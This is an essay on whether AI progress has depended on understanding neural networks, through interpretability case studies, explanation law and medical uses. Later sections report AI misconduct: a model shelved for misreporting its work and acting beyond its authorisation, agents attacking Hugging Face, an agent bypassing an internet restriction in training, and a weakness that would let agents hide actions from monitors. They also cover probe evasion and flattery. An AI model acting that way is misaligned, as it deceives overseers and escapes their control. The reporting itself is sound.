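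Descriptions of neurons come from texts that somebody has already run through the model, so they may not hold for inputs that nobody has tried. Earlier research found that the explanations changed with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that researchers originally hoped to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations, and even to anticipate problems before they appeared. Goodfire's models wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens had. This shows that the descriptions were good enough to lead to inputs beyond the data, but also that 10 billion tokens had not revealed how strongly those neurons could activate.

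## Has progress in AI depended on understanding networks?

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google told the field's largest conference that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He was accepting a prize for an older paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but they understood very poorly. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, added that the word was not an insult, since alchemy produced practical results. He and Rahimi worried about the growing gap between the field's successes and its understanding of its own techniques.

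Yann LeCun of Facebook found Ali Rahimi's word "alchemy" insulting and, more importantly, wrong. His reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and aeroplanes before they had a theory of flight. He thought this was because theorists naturally study simple things and take up complicated ones only once they have become useful. In his own field, researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although the networks worked, partly because nobody could prove that their training would converge.

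That is good evidence against requiring theory before a method is accepted, but Rahimi hadn't asked for that. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help, and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people share what they had learned. He and LeCun did disagree about where effort should go. In a 2018 Science article quoted by Bownds (2018), LeCun worried that moving too much effort towards core understanding could slow innovation. In the same article, Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complained that a paper was more likely to be published for beating a benchmark than for shedding light on how the software worked. If he was right, researchers advanced without much understanding partly because their field rewarded benchmark results more than explanations.

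The steam engine is the usual comparison for progress without understanding. *The Beauty of Something Grown* uses it too, noting that for a long time people knew only that steam engines worked, and that their attempts to find out why led to thermodynamics. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, long before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of the theory in 1824. But Watt did know what was wrong with the engine he improved. By studying a model of it, he found that it used so much steam because every stroke cooled the cylinder, which the next steam then had to reheat. So he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Interpretability research mostly offers this kind of knowledge about a particular system, rather than a general theory, so the steam engine is a poor argument against it.

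### Capability without understanding

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. The points have no natural unit, so a percentage increase would not be meaningful, but the rise is a very large improvement in three and a half years.

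Researchers' understanding of networks did not keep up with progress in AI. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, as telling Wired in 2019 that researchers really didn't know how the networks worked. Yoshua Bengio, another founder, said in 2024 that he doubted anybody would ever interpret their insides, for fundamental reasons. Cammarata may have since shown that neurons are much easier to read than people thought, but he published in October 2026, after companies had built all of these systems, so his findings can't have made them possible.

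Even Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges this, calling it a "surprising anomaly" that the technology is advancing at a staggering pace while understanding of it is not. The essay suggests this could happen because developers have scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls as they add data and computing power. These laws let developers plan a larger model with some confidence that it will be better, without knowing what any part of it will do. In the terms of the first section, developers have understood something about the recipe but very little about the finished network.

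So the claim that progress strictly requires understanding networks is false for the years in which AI has advanced most, though it could still become true. Goodfire says on its company page that every engineering discipline has depended on fundamental science to advance, and that AI is "at that inflection point now". LeCun's list contradicts the first claim, at least for the early years of each technology. The second is a forecast, and the index shows no sign of it yet. Epoch found that the best score grew by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

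### An explanation for a trick

The claim about speed needs cases. A good one to begin with is batch normalisation, which Rahimi had used as an example of a trick that everybody relied on and nobody could properly explain. It rescales activations inside a network so that, over a batch of examples, they have an average of zero and a variance of one. Engineers usually combined it with skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output:

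x_next = x + f(x)

De (2021) said in *Normalizer-Free Networks* that almost all leading image networks since 2016 had used both skip connections and batch normalisation. Researchers later worked out why the combination trains so well. With a skip connection, each block adds its input x to a computed term f(x). Suppose that f(x) has the same variance as x and that the two are uncorrelated. Each block then doubles the variance, which grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, after 100 blocks. If batch normalisation first resets the variance of f's input to 1, each block adds only 1, so the variance grows from 1 to 101 after 100 blocks. The hundredth block then contributes about 1% of the variance of its own output. At the start of training, the deeper blocks therefore pass their input along almost unchanged, and the network stays stable.

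Once researchers knew this, they could get the same effect with less computation. *Fixup Initialization* (2019) describes how to rescale the starting weights so that very deep networks train stably without normalisation, even at the highest learning rates. De and colleagues then designed a family of networks without batch normalisation. One matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading image network, and trained 8.7 times faster, though the two designs also differ in many other ways.

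In this case, understanding why a trick worked led to a better design some years after the trick appeared. Somebody might have found the fix without this understanding, because starting each block at a small size is easy to try. The understanding also came from analysing networks with random starting weights, before they had learned anything. A defender of interpretability needs cases in which people looked inside a trained network.

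### Changes that began with a look inside

The oldest well-known case is an image network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that without understanding, developing better models is "reduced to trial-and-error". They built a tool that projects a network's activations back into pictures to show what in an image activated each part of the network. They applied it to the network with which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012.

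The pictures showed two faults. The first layer consisted of small filters that slide across the image to detect patterns, and they had learned very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained false patterns, known as aliasing, because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time. If a filter's responses to fine stripes at neighbouring positions are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, taking every fourth response gives 1, 1, which loses the stripes, while taking every second gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which keeps them. Zeiler and Fergus cut the step from four pixels to two and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The later layers then received more information, and the error rate fell by 1.7 percentage points. An image counted as an error if the right answer was not among the network's five best guesses.

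Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to decide which combination of filter size and step length to try first. Trial and error would also have found this combination, but training one network took them about 12 days on a single graphics card. Trying all 16 combinations of four filter sizes and four step lengths would have taken about 190 days of computing.

The second case concerns language models. Transformers compare every token with every earlier one, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models need less computation because they keep a running summary of fixed size and update it at each token. In 2022 they were still worse than transformers at language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) investigated what they lacked.

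They used two small tests. Researchers at Anthropic had found attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and argued that this accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its context. The induction test checks for that ability. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1

and then "a", and has to answer "2". Existing state-space models did badly on at least one of the two, so Fu and colleagues built a layer, H3, to pass both:

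output = Q ⊙ Long(Short(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and Short and Long are two memories. The short memory holds the previous token, which helps the model recall what followed "a". The inner multiplication stores "2" in the long memory because the token before it is "a", and excludes "4" because the token before it is "c". When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication lets the stored "2" through.

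The next table gives accuracy on the tests for two-layer models and perplexity on web text for 12-layer models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction | Recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
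| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, which supports the diagnosis. The last two rows give it less support. Gated State Spaces had failed the tests, but with two attention layers added it did almost as well as H3 with the same addition, and better than the transformer. An engineer who knew nothing about recall would have got nearly all of the improvement by adding back a little attention.

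*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes how Mamba, a more flexible design whose update rule depends on the input, replaced H3's fixed construction a year later. Mamba's designers also used an induction test, so the knowledge of what a language model must be able to do remained useful after the layer built from it was replaced.

### Attention sinks and registers

The most useful recent discovery of this kind is probably the attention sink. A model in a long conversation has to store numbers for every earlier token, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only those for the latest tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues found that models broke down as soon as the numbers for the first few tokens were removed, even if those tokens meant nothing. They examined the attention weights and found that most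 layers weighted the first tokens heavily, whatever those tokens were.

The cause lies in the formula. Attention gives each earlier token a score s, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head must assign all its weight even when no token is relevant. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that models learn to put this weight on the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. They fixed the problem by keeping the first four tokens in the store along with the recent ones. Existing models then worked stably on texts of up to four million tokens without retraining.

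Other developers dealt with the cause. In gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, each head has an extra learned number b, which adds exp(b) to the bottom of the fraction. If there are only three tokens, all irrelevant and each scoring −4, the ordinary formula gives each a third of the weight. With the extra term and b = 0, the three together get about 5%, so the head can in effect ignore them all.

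Trial and error has also produced a cure for attention sinks, at least for new models. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team tested more than 30 ways of adding a gate to attention, which can shut off a head's output. The best of them improved the models' performance. The team discovered the effect on attention sinks only afterwards, when they inspected the attention weights and found that the share going to the first token had fallen from 46.7% to 4.8%. An engineer could also have found the repair for existing models, keeping the first four tokens, by trial and error, but would have had little reason to try it without seeing the attention weights.

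Image networks had a similar problem. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues reported that about 2% of the patches in some large models had enormous activations, mostly in plain background such as sky. They trained probes on these activations and found that these patches carried less information than others about their own position and contents, and more about the whole picture. The networks had apparently learned to reuse uninformative patches for internal computation.

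Darcet and colleagues gave the networks a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the odd patches disappeared. Accuracy at classifying images hardly changed, but a method that finds objects from a network's internal maps improved from about 35% to 55% on one dataset when applied to DINOv2, Meta's general-purpose image model. Researchers had tried extra tokens in transformers before, so the idea was easy to come up with, but anyone who judged it by classification accuracy would have seen almost no reason to keep it. Researchers found the fault by inspecting the networks, because the usual score did not measure it.

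In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang and colleagues traced the odd activations to a small set of neurons and redirected those neurons' output to one blank token in an already trained network. This gave much of the benefit of registers without retraining. Of these cases, this one is the least likely to have come from ordinary trial and error, because it required knowing which neurons to change.

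### Training guided by what a network is learning

All these changes affected a network's design or its use. Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training itself, an approach it calls intentional design. The company announced this programme along with $150 million of new investment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. So far, most of the evidence for the programme is the company's own claims.

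Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and train again. Goodfire's essay compares this to a control system with no feedback, and proposes checking what each example would teach the model before training on it. In one example text, a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the arithmetic and also make the model talk like a pirate. Goodfire compared the text's gradient, the direction of change that most reduces the error, with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This produced a list of what the text would strengthen, including pirate talk, arithmetic and a tendency to begin sentences with "So". A developer could then choose to keep only the arithmetic.

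Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the same habit in another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this. It also admits that developers could solve the pirate example by ordinary means, such as generating the same arithmetic without the pirate talk. The method would be more useful when nobody knows in advance what unwanted habits the model would learn from the data.

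A more practical application is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Goodfire trained a probe to detect them from activations and rewarded the model in training when the probe found fewer. The model could learn to fool the probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which reads the text that the model in training writes. The model in training can't alter the copy's activations directly, so it can improve its reward only by writing something different. Goodfire reports that this worked well over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself. The model could still, in principle, learn to write falsehoods that the probe doesn't detect in the frozen copy's activations. A developer relying on trial and error could instead reward a model by checking its statements against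 reference works, which needs no interpretability but would probably be slower and more expensive.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* gives the main objection. If developers punish a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. The paper suggests that Goodfire's approach may be different in structure, but leaves open whether the difference is enough. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability methods and testing with another. That would help only if a model that learned to fool the first set didn't also fool the second, and both sets may well depend on the same features.

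Looking at the data before training carries less of this risk. In June 2026 Goodfire announced a tool for what it calls predictive data debugging. Goodfire had examined preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, and said that the data would have taught models to ignore safety rules and to hallucinate. It also found fan fiction about fish flatulence. A person reading the data would have noticed the fan fiction too, and a language model can now read a whole dataset cheaply. The tool has a real advantage only when the data would teach a model something that isn't visible in any single example.

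In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, even though its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt "off". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace that impression to a particular change in behaviour and its cause. This is plausible, but OpenAI could also have avoided the failure by listening to its testers.

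### How much time does it save?

Inspecting networks has sped up some work. It helped Zeiler and Fergus see where to look for improvements, spared researchers a long series of training runs, and exposed faults in vision transformers that the standard scores missed. But the gains were mostly local: a better first layer, support for longer conversations, and cleaner attention maps. None of these cases suggests that models in 2026 would be much weaker if nobody had ever inspected one.

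The published cases also overstate how much inspection helps, because people write papers when looking inside a network leads to an improvement and seldom when it doesn't. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that when researchers tried to put dictionaries of features to practical use, for example to detect lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods. However, inspection becomes more valuable as training runs become more expensive. Trying 16 versions of a small image network is tedious but feasible, whereas nobody will train 16 versions of a frontier model to find out which one has odd patches. Understanding networks has therefore sped up progress in particular cases and may become more important, but the evidence that it has had a large effect on the field as a whole is weak.

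### Learning from networks

People can also study a network to learn about its subject. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for concepts, in the form of directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept the concepts that rarely appeared in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Then they gave four grandmasters puzzles that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles of the same kind. All four improved. The sample was tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But players of that strength have little left to learn from ordinary puzzles, so the result is still encouraging.

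Biology offers more practical prospects. Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained on genomes with no labels for what any stretch does. When Goodfire applied sparse autoencoders to it, some features matched structures that biologists already knew, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. These matches show that the method finds real biology, but they aren't new discoveries. In a press release reproduced in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, said the tools had extracted "novel biological concepts", but he was speaking as Goodfire's partner in an announcement to investors.

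Goodfire's *Research* page lists later work, including a January 2026 paper on what it calls a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Science is a good place to test interpretability because researchers can check findings independently of the network they came from, for example by testing a biomarker on new patients. But these examples give little support to the claim that progress in AI depends on understanding networks. In both chess and biology, engineers had a capable network first and learned something from it afterwards.

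### When better networks are easier to read

Progress has sometimes produced understanding as a by-product. One example is Cammarata's retrained version of InceptionV1, which used changes that engineers had adopted to improve performance. If his diagnosis is right, researchers spent years trying to understand faults that better engineering removed.

In 2021, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* reported that most of the neurons its researchers examined in one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, were readily interpretable. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. That version of CLIP used skip connections and batch normalisation. Engineers had adopted this combination years before anyone could explain it well. It may have helped make the neurons interpretable, but CLIP had also learned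 from captions written by people, which may be why its neurons corresponded to human ideas.

Hindustan Times describes a common fear among researchers that models will keep becoming more capable without becoming easier to interpret. The image networks suggest this isn't inevitable. The neuron counts in the previous section don't settle whether this is also true of language models.

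## Where does the lack of explanations keep networks from being used or released?

Amodei's claim that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes uses is easier to defend than the claim that AI will stop advancing. A very capable network can go unused because the law forbids its use, the people who would rely on it don't trust it, or its developer decides not to release it. In each case, it matters whether an explanation would have removed the obstacle.

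### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why, or say that the applicant may ask. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that its internal policy ruled the loan out. According to the official comments on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

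The comments also suggest how to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, using either the applicants who just passed or all applicants. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and the pass mark is 80:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
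| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 83 | 78 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is on residence when compared with those who barely passed (15 points, against 5 for debts), but on debts when compared with everyone (8 points, against 5 for residence). The comments allow both methods, so even for a simple scorecard, the law does not treat one explanation as the only correct one.

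A deep network doesn't score each factor separately. Suppose a lender used the three-unit network from the first section and approved a loan when the output was 1. An applicant with both inputs on would get 0, and switching off either input would change the output to 1. Here the lender could name both factors as reasons for the refusal. With hundreds of interacting inputs, the lender would need a method for choosing which to name and a way to check that the method chose correctly.

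The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once held that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, and that not understanding their own methods is no defence (*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, 2022). It added in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders who ticked a reason other than the real one on its sample form.

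The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The rule they interpreted is still in force. The bureau amended the regulation in 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) don't concern the notices, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, in a copy from August 2026, has the same wording on reasons as before. So a lender that can't identify its real reasons still seems to be in breach, although the bureau no longer says so explicitly.

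One of the amendments may also reduce the demand for explanations, because it removed the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a practice that looked neutral but harmed a protected group more than others. That test had given lenders a reason to find out whether a model was using another factor as a stand-in for race.

### The customer and the ten-euro contract

European law gives people a more general right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The court in Vienna saw signs that this account was inaccurate, because the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

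The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

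In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

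The company can answer that last question without knowing how its model works inside. It can change one entry, run the model again and see whether the score changes. For the three-unit network, "you would have been approved if the first input had been off" is true and easy to check without knowing what h1 and h2 do. But this explanation is far weaker than the ones interpretability researchers look for, because it covers only one person and the changes somebody thought to try.

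The words "actually applied" still require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible story about equal weighting would fail if the company had done something else. The company can't simply cite trade secrets either. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect its secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

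The right applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone, but the Court interprets this broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as one if another company "draws strongly" on it. A phone operator therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the refusal to the customer.

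### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has two further provisions about explanations for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. These instructions must describe the system's means of explaining its output "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly oblige developers to build such means.

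Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives someone who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could explain the system's role by saying that it produced a score and that an employee refused every application below a threshold. The bank would also have to explain the main elements of the decision, which may have a human reason as well as a computed one.

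Article 86 has several exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists an exemption for safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, where a failure could do great harm. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows that the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In an opinion piece written before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, questioned how much the article adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. The article's clearest addition is probably that it covers decisions a person makes with the help of an AI system, which the GDPR right may not cover.

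Companies have more time to prepare than the EU AI Act first allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

None of these laws requires anyone to explain what a network's neurons do, so Amodei's remark that legal duties keep AI out of mortgage assessments is only partly right. Lenders can use a network if they can identify and check the real reasons for a refusal. When the inputs are items such as income and debts, changing them and seeing how the decision changes may be enough. Finding the reasons would be much harder with a language model that read a whole application, including letters and bank statements, because there is no short list of factors to vary. A later section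 discusses whether the available methods give trustworthy reasons.

### Asthma, aspirin and X-rays

Doctors can refuse to use a network even when no law stops them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the first as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But the researchers judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

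The researchers decided against using the network because of a rule found by a different system, which learned readable rules from the same data. The rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the data because the hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The researchers could have deleted the rule from the readable system, but they couldn't tell whether the network had learned the same thing, or what other misleading patterns it had learned.

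In this case, the lack of explanations kept the more accurate model out of use. More testing on the same records wouldn't have helped, because the mistake would have raised the network's score. A clinical trial might have exposed the mistake, but it would have put the patients with asthma at some risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that doctors should ask for careful evidence from trials that a system works for a particular purpose, rather than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without agreeing on how it works. Many convincing theories about why a treatment should work have also turned out to be wrong. London therefore thinks that demanding explanations could harm patients if it led doctors to use less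 accurate systems.

I would put more weight on this argument if a network were more like a drug.

A trial of a network supports its use in hospitals like those where it was tested, but is weaker evidence for other hospitals or later versions. A network's output depends on the scanners, record-keeping and habits of the hospital that supplies its data, and its developer may replace it with a new version within months, whereas a drug is the same in every hospital and human bodies change slowly. This is a reason to repeat trials and monitor results afterwards, but not obviously a reason to require explanations.

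In practice, regulators have mostly sided with London. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. It doesn't require an explanation of what a network's neurons do before approving a device.

Explanations might still help doctors notice when a network is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to judge the likely causes of acute respiratory failure from descriptions of patients. Some saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw the chest X-ray with shading over the parts that had supposedly influenced the model. In some cases the researchers deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Without the model's help, the clinicians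 were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations helped little with the biased model, where they mattered most. It did about two points less damage with them, a difference that could easily have been chance. The clinicians judged written cases rather than treating patients, and they saw shaded pictures, a crude form of explanation. A readable rule such as "asthma lowers the risk" would probably have alerted more clinicians. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi et al., 2021) had already advised hospitals to rely on thorough validation rather than on explanations of individual decisions. The experiment supports that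 advice for the kind of explanation it tested.

### Soldiers and banks

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that advanced AI can be challenging to use in defence and wherever else "lives are at stake" because its behaviour is hard to predict. The plan links this unpredictability to the fact that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

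On this account, armed forces need predictability, and explanations are one way to get it. The plan gives no example of a system that the Pentagon rejected because nobody could explain it. It also urges the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and in the same month the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Opacity didn't stop the Pentagon from buying these companies' models, though it may well have limited what the armed forces let the models do.

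In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), who work in banking, applied mechanistic interpretability to financial tasks such as trading, sentiment analysis of financial text, and detecting bias and hallucinations. They wanted to see what a model was representing and to change its behaviour by adjusting those representations. They acknowledge that financial firms have not widely adopted these methods. Their experiments show that banks have a use for such tools, but they don't show that banks are delaying language models until the tools are ready.

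### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen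 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users.

These complaints are about how the model behaved in tests. OpenAI did not give the lack of an explanation as its reason for withholding the model. A full explanation would not by itself have made the model fit to release, because understanding a fault does not fix it.

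By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, although it had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown weaknesses and attack secure systems without human help. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Nobody had a complete account of the internals of either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI released the first and held back the second, citing a difference in their test results.

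A better understanding of the model might still have helped OpenAI fix it and release it. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. If researchers could separate what makes a model persist from what makes it ignore its limits, they might be able to remove only the second. That is speculation, since OpenAI hasn't said how it tried to fix the problem or why the attempt failed.

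In August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level of cybersecurity risk, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. This case is much closer to the argument from opacity, because the company acted on what it didn't know. But it was uncertain about how capable the model was, not about how it worked. By early September, OpenAI had decided that the model was at the critical level, and released it with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

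### Pausing and resuming training

OpenAI also interrupted training twice. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks.

The other interruption followed an incident on 20 September. According to Mint, an agent that was supposed to be working offline bypassed a restriction on internet addresses during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so this incident was separate from the shelved release, though the two came within days of each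 other.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). To test the new defences, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It tried to limit what an agent could do, whatever the agent's reasons, and did not wait for an explanation of why the first agent had gone looking for a way out.

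That approach lets development continue without interpretability, but it depends on the barriers and monitoring. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

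## Why are manipulated inputs a security problem for networks nobody can read?

Barriers and monitoring limit the damage when a network misbehaves, but an attacker may be able to choose an input that makes it misbehave. The security argument in the first section assumes that attackers can find such inputs when testers have missed them. The earliest evidence came from image networks, which can misclassify an object after changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers have since found texts that make language models break their developers' rules or act against their users. Opacity only partly explains these failures, because a classifier that anyone can read can fail in the same way.

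### Many small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Suppose f(x) is the class that a network assigns to the input x, and that this class is correct. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

|d_i| ≤ ε for every i, and f(x + d) is wrong.

Here d is a list of changes, one for each number in the input, and ε is the largest change allowed. Without this limit, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the network would be right to change its answer.

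Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear classifier has this weakness. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total score is above zero. To raise the score, an attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each change then pushes the score up, and the total is

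shift = ε × average size of a weight × number of inputs.

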